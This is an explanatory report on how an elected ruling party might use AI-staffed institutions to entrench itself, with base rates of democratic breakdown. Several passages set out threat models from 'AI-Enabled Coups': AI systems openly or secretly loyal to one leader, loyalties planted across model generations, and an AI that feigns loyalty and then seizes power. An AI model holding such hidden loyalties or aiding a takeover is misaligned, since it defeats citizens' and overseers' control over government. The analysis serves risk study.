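# Could a ruling party use AI-changed institutions to end democracy, and what signals would show it?

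## What an authoritarian takeover by an elected party is

An authoritarian takeover by an elected party has occurred when a government that came to office lawfully can no longer be voted out in practice, and neither the courts nor the legislature can stop it. The party can reach this point without cancelling elections or using military force. Political scientists have studied attempts in countries including Turkey, Ecuador and Hungary, and most of their terms predate today's AI. AI matters here because governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and a government that gives this work to AI systems needs fewer of them.

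### Coups, executive coups and backsliding

In a coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally try to oust the sitting executive, as officers in Mali did in March 2012. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office suspends the constitution to take more power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. In democratic backsliding, a government dismantles the checks on its power piece by piece, often legally, as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party did in Turkey in the years after it won the 2002 election.

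These definitions follow political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), except in how they use "backsliding". Bermeo applies the word to any state-led weakening of democratic institutions, including coups. This report follows other scholars in using it only for the gradual kind, which fits a party already in office.

Bermeo calls the gradual kind of takeover executive aggrandizement. An elected executive weakens the institutions that could challenge it, one after another. Each change is made through some kind of vote or by lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the government can present it as what voters asked for. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs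 the judiciary. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

Ecuador followed a similar path under Rafael Correa. In a referendum, 82% of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. He then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and make the laws itself. His government changed how the state licensed parties, drew districts and allotted seats. It also ran social programmes that cut poverty sharply, and in 2013 his party won 73% of the seats. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. But Correa, facing mass protests and defeats in local elections, announced he would not stand in 2017, so even a long series of such changes does not necessarily end in takeover.

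Correa's and Erdoğan's actions included entrenchment, which means changing rules, staff or resources to make the party in power harder to vote out. Bermeo lists methods such as packing electoral commissions, hampering voter registration, keeping rivals off the ballot and spending public money on the ruling party's campaign. Most of this happens long before polling day, and little of it is obviously illegal. Motive is also hard to prove, because established democracies often change their election laws too.

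Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, describes two reforms that nobody could have told apart by reading the law. Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Erdoğan in Turkey both opened national elections to more citizens living abroad. Both spoke of extending political rights, and both plainly hoped to gain votes. Turks in Germany proved reliable supporters of Erdoğan, while Berlusconi's reform backfired.

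### Elections that are real but unfair

Backsliding often stops well short of dictatorship. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way describe civilian regimes in which opposition parties compete seriously for power through elections and other democratic institutions, but the incumbents' abuse of the state puts the opposition at a heavy disadvantage. A regime is competitive authoritarian when that abuse violates at least one of three conditions: free elections, broad protection of civil liberties, and a reasonably level playing field.

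The playing field is listed separately because a government can tilt it without closing a newspaper or stuffing a ballot box. If businessmen who depend on the ruling party own the private press, the opposition loses coverage even though no one has broken an election law. Incumbents in every democracy have some advantage through patronage jobs, local spending and easier access to the media. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way count that advantage as authoritarian only when it seriously limits the opposition's ability to compete. Deciding when it does takes judgement, and careful people classify the same country differently.

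In their scheme, a country is fully authoritarian when the opposition has no viable legal way to contest executive power. China has no national elections, and Uzbekistan has held elections whose outcome nobody doubted. Takeover as defined above lies near the threshold for full authoritarianism, so a country can be competitive authoritarian for decades without a takeover.

### Winning, governing forcefully and becoming unremovable

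Botswana best illustrates how little a party's long winning streak proves. The Botswana Democratic Party had governed for 58 years, since independence. Levitsky and Way classed the country as competitive authoritarian because, although the voting and counting were reasonably clean, money, media access and the use of state institutions all favoured the ruling party. In the October 2024 election, the opposition won 36 of 61 seats and the ruling party won 4, according to Kujenga Amani's *Democratic Governance and Electoral Transitions in Botswana* (2025). President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the final results were out, Motseta (2024) reported in *Seismic change in Botswana*. Kujenga Amani's article calls the earlier system a façade of democracy, but voters were able to end it.

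Forceful government within the law is also different from an authoritarian takeover. Adam Przeworski holds that a regime is democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. On this minimalist view, a government may pass laws that many citizens find hateful and still be democratic. His examples are the Polish Law and Justice party's policies against abortion and gay rights, and a French immigration law that he calls racist but about 70% of French survey respondents supported.

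A serious objection to the minimalist view is that constitutions name values no passing majority may override, so a government that violates them is no longer democratic, however many votes it won. Przeworski answers that people disagree about which values those are, and that the more of them a definition of democracy includes, the fewer democracies it fits. The minimalist view is better for spotting a takeover because a supporter and an opponent of the government can apply it and get the same answer. Its drawback is that it leaves out injustice that keeps the next election intact. But it covers more than it seems to, because free choice depends on free speech, neutral election administration and predictable law. A harsh policy therefore counts toward takeover when it falls on journalists, election officials or judges.

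Of these conditions, only becoming unremovable amounts to takeover. Przeworski's example is Vladimir Putin, who took open and hidden measures that made it impossible to remove him from office.

### How to tell

Three questions separate a takeover from everything short of it, and an outsider can answer them largely from public events.

*Could the government lose the next national election, and would it leave?* Levitsky and Way give usable signs that a government cannot lose: it regularly keeps major candidates out of the race, it prevents opposition parties from campaigning in public, or its fraud is so large that the official result bears no visible relation to the votes. Whether a government would leave is harder to establish, because only a defeat settles it, and Botswana went 58 years without one. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* explains why Przeworski's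 dictum that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections" matters, and history suggests that parties have to learn to accept defeat. Przeworski's 2014 LSE essay, *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, counts 68 countries where, as of 2008, no election had ever transferred power peacefully between parties. Before a defeat, the available evidence is indirect: whether the country has had such handovers before, and how the ruling party behaves when it loses regional or midterm contests.

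Only rulings against the government test whether it obeys the courts. A government that has filled the courts with its own people may comply with every judgment because every judgment goes its way. To interpret a record of full compliance, observers therefore need to know how often the government loses on matters it cares about and how the judges got their seats.

*Can the legislature cut off the government's money or dismiss it?* The answer is yes if a different majority, once elected, would still have these powers. The current majority's loyalty isn't evidence either way, because in a parliamentary system the majority normally supports the government. Ecuador's Congress lost these powers when the constituent assembly sent it into recess.

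A takeover is complete when the answer to all three questions is no. If one safeguard has failed and the others work, the country is backsliding, and the remaining safeguards can still repair the damage.

The United States in late 2026 shows why the test and the labels need to be kept separate. In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, Levitsky and Way (2026) argue that the country crossed into competitive authoritarianism during Donald Trump's second presidency, to a degree comparable with Hungary under Viktor Orbán. They also argue that voters will probably remove the incumbents. In an interview days before the November 2026 midterms, published as a *Transcript* by The New Republic, Way insists that the label would still apply after a Democratic victory. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, written the day after the vote, McFaul reports Democratic wins in the House, the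 Senate and the governorships, and concludes that the institutions held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they judge different things. Levitsky and Way assess how the administration used the Justice Department and other agencies against its critics between elections, which the midterms did not undo. Michael McFaul asks whether voters could still punish the administration, and they did. By the three questions, no takeover had happened, because the ruling party lost a national election and now faces a Congress with the votes to refuse it money. But the presidency was not on the ballot, so whether the party would give up the executive remains open until 2028. In Hungary, the ruling party has already given up the executive. According to Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy*, an electoral coalition led by defectors from Orbán's own party brought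 him down.

### One office before and after AI

AI-driven institutional change is the transfer of work, judgement or control inside public institutions from people to AI systems. It affects politics partly by changing state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it orders.

A hypothetical benefits agency has 2,000 caseworkers. The law allows it to review any claim at any time, but it only has enough staff to review about one in twenty each year. A minister who wants to punish a region that votes for the opposition orders the agency to review every claim there and stop payments wherever a document is missing.

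The director's order has to pass through managers to hundreds of human caseworkers, who must spend months on it while their other work piles up. Some ask for the legal basis, others go slowly or overlook a missing form because they know the family, and sooner or later somebody sends the order to a journalist.

Now suppose an AI system has replaced the caseworkers. To carry out the minister's order, a handful of people edit the system's instructions. The system reads every file overnight, and the letters go out by morning. The law and the minister are the same as before, but the agency can now use all of its legal power instead of a twentieth of it, and the caseworkers who might have objected no longer work there.

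Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes two ways AI could remove limits on a government's power. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. Government employees can also use discretion, refuse an order or expose it, and a leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove that check. The paper groups the dangers into AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. It discusses future risks rather than past cases, and assumes AI far more capable than what existed when it was published in April 2025.

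Automation could also improve the same agency. Claimants might get their money sooner, and caseworkers' prejudices would no longer decide who receives benefits. If the system records every instruction, a court investigating the minister has firmer evidence than clerks' memories. A January 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper likewise treats government services as an area where AI brings democracy both threats and opportunities. Forethought itself expects pressure on governments to make their AI systems follow the law, and does not think such systems will be slavishly loyal by default. Automation alone is therefore weak evidence either way. Far more depends on what the system does when an order conflicts with the law, who can change its instructions, and who outside the ministry can see those changes.

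### Any party, and what to check

Bermeo notes that leaders of "varied ideological hues" have taken this route. Correa promised a citizens' revolution, and Erdoğan leads a party with religious roots. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade curtailed protest rights and created an upper house dominated by his own appointees. *Democracy in Trouble*, which pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not, finds that these incumbents share tactics and often target the media, civil society and the judiciary. The motive may even be defensive. Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, and a party that expects the same has a reason to protect itself that has little to do with ideology.

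Some parties may still be more dangerous than others at a given moment. Way calls the Republican Party openly anti-democratic and expects the United States to swing between soft authoritarianism under one party and a poorly working democracy under the other. Evidence of the parties' conduct can support or refute that claim. The same three questions apply to whichever party governs. AI systems also outlast the government that installs them, so a party that builds an obedient administration builds it for its successors too. Forethought makes a related "veil of ignorance" argument that everyone, including powerful leaders, has reason to want safeguards when they do not know who will be in a position to seize power.

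The three questions can confirm a takeover, but they give little warning of one. For warning, an observer has to look at the people whose cooperation a government needs. The research that Truthdig describes covers thousands of social groups, among them businesses, unions and security forces, in dictatorships and backsliding democracies since the Cold War. It puts the chance of stopping backsliding at about 7.5% when opponents rely only on litigation, legislation and voting, and at about 53% when broad civil resistance joins in. The gap probably overstates what protest achieves, since mass movements form more easily against governments that are already losing their friends. It is still a good reason to look beyond courts and ballots. Five checks cover the ground:

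- Force: can soldiers and police still refuse an unlawful order?
- Administration: can civil servants still refuse, delay or expose one?
- Surveillance: how easily can the state single out its opponents?
- Removal: can voters, courts and the legislature still stop the government or replace it?
- Control of the AI: who decides what the government's AI systems will do, and what they will refuse to do?

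## Why AI could let a ruling party need fewer people

The benefits agency's caseworkers are one case of a wider dependence. Police officers make a government's arrests, soldiers guard its buildings, and workers and companies produce the wealth it taxes. The worry about AI starts from that dependence and runs in four steps:

1. Rulers depend on large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. This dependence limits rulers, because people can refuse an order, stall it, strike or tell a journalist.
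3. AI systems can do the work of many of these people, and developers can make the systems obedient.
4. A ruler who swaps people for such systems therefore faces a weaker limit.

The main statement of this argument is the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They worry about coups by company executives and generals as well as heads of state, so parts of the paper matter less for a party that already governs.

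Davidson later gave an example of rulers' dependence on cooperation in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers in Ghana had taken power by force, but so many parts of society disliked how they governed that the officers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. They had needed the help of people who no longer wanted to give it. Davidson suggests that with powerful enough AI, a junta might replace those people.

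### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors name three dangers. The one a governing party could most easily bring about is *singular loyalty*, in which an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and run only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure from him.

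The president in this story could demand obedience from staff without planning a takeover. Any leader would like staff who do what he asks, and a head of government has lawful authority over much of the administration, so the demand can look like ordinary management.

A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Davidson and his co-authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. He could order the AI systems that do the company's research to plant the loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until an army or a ministry bought a model that carried it. A governing party has less use for secret loyalties because it can give its orders openly. But they could help the party if the executive were its ally, or harm it if he were not.

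*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Training costs keep rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete, and a company whose AI designs better AI could get far ahead of its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons and decide who may use it. A president could end up with an AI adviser far better at law and political strategy than anything the opposition, the courts or the legislature can use. He could ask it how to deploy obedient AI systems without judges blocking them, and whether the army's AI would follow him in a crisis.

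Forethought sketches how an elected government might go from backsliding to an executive coup. A head of state cites national security to put all development of the most advanced AI under a new agency, and keeps the strongest systems for himself. They help his party tailor its messages and win landslides, and he uses them to watch the population and choose which opponents to take to court. Then he stages a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Nobody can stop him when he dissolves the legislature.

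The landslides are the least certain step on this path. Voters hear rival messages, have settled loyalties and blame governments for high prices, and nobody has shown that better persuasion can reliably overcome these obstacles in a national election. But much of the path doesn't depend on landslides. Governments with human staff have prosecuted selectively and rewritten the rules, and a party that wins narrowly can still do the same if it has a cheap, obedient administration.

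### What a smaller winning coalition does

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offers a theory of this dependence that sorts people by their importance to a ruler's survival. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is however many voters it takes to win. In a junta, the coalition may be a few dozen officers.

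A ruler can please the coalition with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water, or with private rewards that only the coalition gets, such as cash, contracts and jobs. Private rewards work badly when the coalition is large, because each member's share is small.

In an invented country of 10 million people, the government has $1 billion to spend each year, enough to fund five projects at $200 million each. Every resident values clean water at $600 a year, clinics at $300, schools at $150, roads at $80 and street lighting at $60. The ruler can cancel any project and divide its $200 million among the coalition. Because a rival is always ready to offer the coalition a better deal, the ruler chooses the mix of projects and payments that its members like best.

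| Size of winning coalition | What one cancelled project pays each member | Projects the ruler still funds | Total cash for each member | Value of projects to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $50 | All five | None | $1,190 |
| 1 million | $200 | Water and clinics | $600 | $900 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | None | $10,000 | Nothing |

As the coalition shrinks, its members do better and everyone else does worse. The ruler's character is the same in every row, so the difference comes from how many people he answers to.

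A small coalition is also more loyal, according to the theory. Suppose a new ruler would choose his coalition at random from a selectorate of 8 million. A current member's chance of a place would be one in two if the coalition has 4 million members, and one in eighty if it has 100,000. Someone who deserts the ruler with the smaller coalition gives up $10,000 a year for a one-in-eighty chance of getting it back. Few members would take that risk, so the ruler can pay them less and keep some of the money himself.

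In a working democracy the winning coalition consists of voters, and AI doesn't replace voters. A party that automates its tax office still needs as many votes as before. The coalition shrinks only if the party uses its obedient administration to make votes count for less, for example by striking opponents off the register or prosecuting their candidates. After that, the party needs mainly the people who keep the administration running, and the theory predicts that everyone else's clinics and schools will get worse. Davidson and his co-authors describe the extreme case, in which a ruler replaces even his closest allies with AI.

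Researchers dispute the statistical evidence for the theory. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the effect of coalition size largely disappears after a proper correction for how democratic each country is. Bueno de Mesquita's group ran new tests and still found an effect.

### Money without taxpayers

Citizens also restrain governments by paying for them. A government funded by oil or minerals needs less from its taxpayers and often becomes less accountable to them, which is part of what economists call the "resource curse". Forethought expects something similar if governments could raise huge revenues by taxing AI companies. A ruler would then have less economic reason to make sure citizens prosper.

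Suppose taxes on wages and on what wage-earners buy supply 80% of a government's revenue, and a general strike stops half of that. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If automated companies later supply 80% of revenue and human work only 20%, the same strike costs the government 10%, so it can wait for the strike to end.

The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that industrialisation and mass armies gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage, which AI could take away. Industrialisation gathered workers in cities, where they could organise and strike, and states that relied on mass armies faced demands for representation from the people who had to fight. The essay acknowledges, however, that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

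The oil analogy has limits. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. An AI company can also move some of its engineers and computers abroad, while oil stays in the ground whoever governs. A company that provided most of a state's revenue would also have a lot of influence over its ruler. Few countries could rely on AI revenue soon. Hungary and Venezuela have no large AI industry to tax, and the United States still raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages.

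### Amodei and Botvinick

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that today's autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. His main fear is having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

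Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with strong AI. Democracies normally have safeguards to stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on the population. AI tools that need very few operators could get around these, and he notes that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would not ban autonomous weapons or AI strategic advice, because democracies also need them against autocracies, but he wants great care and perhaps oversight from outside the executive.

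This position is uncomfortable when the threat is a country's own ruling party, because whoever governs a democracy also gets the weapons meant to defend it. Amodei acknowledges this risk, comparing armed democracies to an immune system that can attack the body. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic was supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he had a commercial interest in part of what he recommends.

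*AI and Political Freedom* (Botvinick, 2026) describes dangers that don't require a ruler to replace people with AI. Mass unemployment could make people more receptive to authoritarian appeals. A security crisis could let a government abuse emergency powers, and using AI in intelligence work could lead to politicised surveillance. None of these dangers requires robot soldiers or AI that can outwit every politician, so they could arise with much weaker AI than Forethought assumes.

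If frightened or unemployed voters turn to a strongman, an observer should expect his coalition to grow at first, and he may win honest elections before he ends them. As remedies, Matthew Botvinick proposes stronger institutions and ways for citizens to take a fuller part in politics. He is a senior fellow at Yale Law School and leads research on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic, so he and Amodei are not independent sources.

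### How much human refusal protects now

Rulers clearly need many people, but it is less certain that this need restrains them, because people who dislike an order often carry it out anyway. Davidson explained one reason to Filan, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In a military coup, soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side is going to win. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that senior generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can win this way even when the majority preferred the old government, because nobody in the majority knows how many others feel the same.

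So a ruler may get a whole army to obey after persuading only a small part of it. This is much harder in an established democracy. Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which makes it very difficult for a president to get their help with a coup. South Korean soldiers' reluctance to enforce martial law in December 2024 supports this. AI would give some efficiency to a dictatorship that already has willing police, but an established democracy has more to lose because refusing orders is more likely to work there.

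A plotter also doesn't have to replace everyone. When Filan suggested that a varied population of AI systems would be harder to use for a coup, Davidson answered that 10% of them might be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing. Keeping government AI neutral in a constitutional dispute could therefore help whoever moves first.

However, a ruler will always need some people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that autonomous forces would still require supply chains, maintenance and organisation. People would also have to run the data centres and hold the passwords. If the benefits agency described earlier replaced its 2,000 caseworkers with 20 engineers, the engineers would be easier for the minister to select, pay and watch, and fewer people could leak information. But one angry engineer might stop the whole system, which no caseworker could do. Selectorate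 theory doesn't account for this difference when it treats supporters as interchangeable.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Davidson and his co-authors assumed that AI systems would be better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion, public administration and weapons design, and would be able to control robots that could replace soldiers. In April 2025, they thought it plausible that such systems would exist within five or ten years.

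They also estimated that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion human-equivalent copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect such rapid progress. It estimates that more computing power, better algorithms and refinements after training were together improving the best models each year as much as a thirtyfold increase in training computation would.

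*Hacking* comes closest to what they assumed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. A government would now need fewer skilled people to break into an opposition party's files.

The assumption partly holds for AI research. Amodei reported in January 2026 that AI wrote all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. AI has since taken on more of the research, but people still direct it, so an executive still needs colleagues to build a new model, and they would notice what he was doing.

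*Persuasion and strategy* are harder to judge. Davidson told Filan that recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including one comparing AI and human comments on Reddit. AI can clearly be persuasive, but influencing people in an experiment falls far short of controlling an electorate. Political strategy is even harder to test because each real contest happens only once.

*Robot soldiers* cannot currently replace any army's infantry. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but Amodei says they are not yet fully autonomous. Forethought cites a rough estimate that the cost of operating a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1, but this will matter only once the robots can do a soldier's job.

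*Exclusive access* exists in a mild form. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in its Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase. The partners were to repair weaknesses in important software before attackers could find them. That is a good reason to restrict a dangerous model, and a company, not a ruling party, made the decision. Several companies also still compete to build the best systems. It would be much more worrying if a government took over deciding who gets access and left out the legislature and the courts.

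Late-2026 AI can therefore reduce the number of analysts, programmers and caseworkers a government needs, but not the number of people it needs to make arrests or surround a parliament. For now, this makes faster backsliding, in which software helps a party use its legal powers to the full, a greater concern than a coup without soldiers.

### What could stop it

*Opponents have AI too.* In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says people can use AI to resist surveillance, control and propaganda. He also describes legislators who use it to help write laws and so rely less on lobbyists. An opposition party could use it to check thousands of rule changes overnight. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. But Amodei says people need AI about as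 powerful as the attacker's to defend themselves, and ordinary citizens may not have it.

Even if the government and the opposition used the same AI model, the government would have an advantage. Only the government can audit a business, stop a benefit or order an arrest, and AI makes those powers more effective. The opposition can use AI to prepare better lawsuits and campaigns, which help as long as judges will hear the lawsuits and the elections are real. Shared access is therefore most useful early in backsliding.

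*Adoption is slow.* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades. Developers need time to turn a new capability into a reliable product, and organisations then have to change their rules and habits. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. If governments change as slowly, voters and courts will have several election cycles to respond.

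In response to a similar argument about jobs, Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but thinks the delay will be shorter than many people expect. A political takeover could also be quicker than an economic transformation, because a party doesn't need to automate the whole economy. It may only need to automate the tax office, the police databases and the body that runs elections. It can order these offices to adopt AI, and an emergency gives it an excuse to skip testing.

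Courts and legislatures could also be too slow to oversee a fast-moving ministry. Their position would resemble one imagined in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where a century of technical change happens while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Narayanan and Kapoor still have a good case against predictions of a sudden takeover, because hurried government computer projects often fail, and a party that botches people's pensions makes enemies.

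*AI might refuse more reliably than people.* A police officer who receives an illegal order has to think about his pension, his family and what his colleagues will do. An AI system trained to follow the law would have none of these concerns, and every copy could refuse in the same way. The radio-station trick wouldn't work on systems whose decisions don't depend on which side is winning. If governments bought such systems, automation could strengthen the check that Forethought fears losing, which is the refusal of illegal orders.

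An AI system meant to follow the law may not have enough information to decide what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may both claim to have the law on their side. If the system defers to the president, it helps him take over. Forethought considers having AI systems follow a committee's interpretation of the law instead, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup. Leaders could also use AI to write legal justifications that other AI systems would accept. If one copy of a system accepts a bad argument, every other copy may accept it too, whereas 2,000 caseworkers would probably disagree about it.

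A government buying AI may also want systems that don't refuse its orders. Davidson told Filan that, under current law, it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. Replacing people with AI therefore frees a ruler from needing their cooperation only if the AI obeys him, which depends on what developers build, what governments buy and what legislators allow.

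*A usurper might lose control of his AI.* A system that only pretended to be loyal could help a ruler take over and then seize power for itself. Davidson and his co-authors accept this possibility. It gives a cautious ruler a reason to hold back, but only if he sees the danger. Few people would attempt a coup with obviously unreliable AI, so the main worry is a disloyal system that passes the ruler's tests. A ruler who expects to go to prison if he loses office may take the risk anyway. If he is wrong about who controls the AI, citizens will already have lost the means to remove him.

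## How often elected governments have ended democracy

To judge the arguments about AI, it helps to know how often elected governments have ended democracy without it. A base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, gives an observer a starting probability before considering news about a particular country. That figure can be below 1% or close to 80%, depending on which event the observer counts, which countries they treat as comparable and how many years they look ahead.

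### Fewer coups, more gradual decline

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) is the standard list of coups, and they still update it. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, which uses the updated list, gives 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), there was an attempt in about 4% and a successful coup in about 2%. Attempts were unevenly distributed. Bolivia alone had 23, and eleven countries had almost a third of the total. Attempts have become rarer, particularly since the end of the Cold War, according to Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*.

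The list of coups doesn't show how often ruling parties have ended democracy, because it leaves out executive coups, in which the leader already holds office.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project run from the University of Gothenburg, uses the word "autocratization" for any substantial loss of democracy. The term applies whether soldiers or an elected government cause the loss, and whether the country was a democracy or already a dictatorship. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 countries in such a decline in 2005, a record 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025. Twenty-eight of those 44 countries were democracies when the decline began.

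Democracy's decline looks worse when counted by people than by countries. By V-Dem's figures, 74% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50% in 2005. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, accounts for much of the rise. The number of democracies fell far less, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. Some countries are so close to the threshold between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

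A base rate for governments should count countries, and by that count democracies rarely collapse outright. Kaufman (2025) makes this point, citing Daniel Treisman, who notes that the share of countries that are democracies is close to its all-time high. The share that are liberal democracies, with strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, has fallen more. Treisman found that it had dropped from 24% to 19% since 2010.

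### How experts score a democracy

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. They answer questions about a country, such as whether its legislature would investigate wrongdoing by the executive, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the answers, adjusts for how strictly each expert grades, and produces scores with margins of error. The main score, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. It covers elections, freedom of speech and association, and the limits that courts, legislatures and the law place on the executive.

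Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, has its analysts answer 25 questions about each country's political rights and civil liberties. Each answer earns up to 4 points, for a total out of 100, and outside advisers review the results. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, covers only the United States. Several times a year it asks hundreds of colleagues at American universities, and a sample of the public, to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The academics' average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025.

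V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179, and V-Dem moved it from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy", a category for countries with free elections but weaker checks on the executive. Given the margin of error, it could still belong in the higher category. The score for the legislature's constraints on the executive fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the score for the courts' constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about ten in Turkey.

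V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years when a country holds them, so the election part of the American score for 2025 rests on the 2024 vote. The 2026 score will cover the midterms. The 2025 score is therefore evidence that checks on the government between elections weakened fast, but it provides almost no evidence about whether voters can still remove the government.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

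All three organisations rely on judgement, and some political scientists suspect that the judges have changed more than the countries they rate. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at facts that need little interpretation, such as how incumbents perform in elections. If governments everywhere were making elections less fair, incumbents should be doing better in them. The two found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

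Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between their results and the experts' scores. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the media they follow keep warning about democracy, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that do not show up in election results. Little and Meng lean towards doubting that democracy has declined, but concede they cannot rule out a decline that only human judgement can detect.

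Carl Henrik Knutsen and his co-authors, several of whom work on V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), mainly arguing that every measure trades coverage against the risk of bias. They argue that easily counted facts leave out much of what democracy consists of, so they cannot serve as a gold standard for checking the experts. They also question whether there is good evidence that experts have raised their standards. For Freedom House, Gorokhovskaia disputes in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that an American media echo chamber explains the organization's scores.

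Both sides have a point about incumbents. A government can pack a court or have allies buy newspapers years before either affects a vote, which supports Knutsen. But an incumbent's defeat is the best available proof that voters can still remove a government, and an expert who has spent years documenting abuses may give it too little weight.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) takes a position between the two camps. It uses observable facts to predict what three well-known indices should show. It finds some backsliding, but this began later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. Freedom House's scores matched the observable facts least well.

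The disagreement is about the global average. Little and Meng (2024) say in their closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone in the debate accepts that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. The dispute still matters for base rates because most recent ones come from V-Dem's data. If V-Dem's experts have become stricter, they now record breakdowns in some countries that they would have rated as flawed democracies in the 1990s, and the recent rates are too high.

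When a single country's score changes, it makes sense to check whether countable facts changed with it. In the United States, the president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor. This modestly supports V-Dem's view that the legislature is giving up its role, but a narrowly divided Congress that struggles to pass anything could produce the same numbers.

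### The risk in an average year

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counts 36 democracies that broke down after 1993. If its data span about 27 years, with an average of around 85 democracies, each democracy's risk of breaking down was roughly 1.6% a year. This figure includes democracies overthrown by soldiers, so the rate at which elected governments ended democracy is lower.

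If a democracy has a 1% risk of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so its ten-year risk of breakdown is about 9.6%. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, the ten-year risk is about 15%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but in any real country it is concentrated in the years after a government hostile to democracy takes office.

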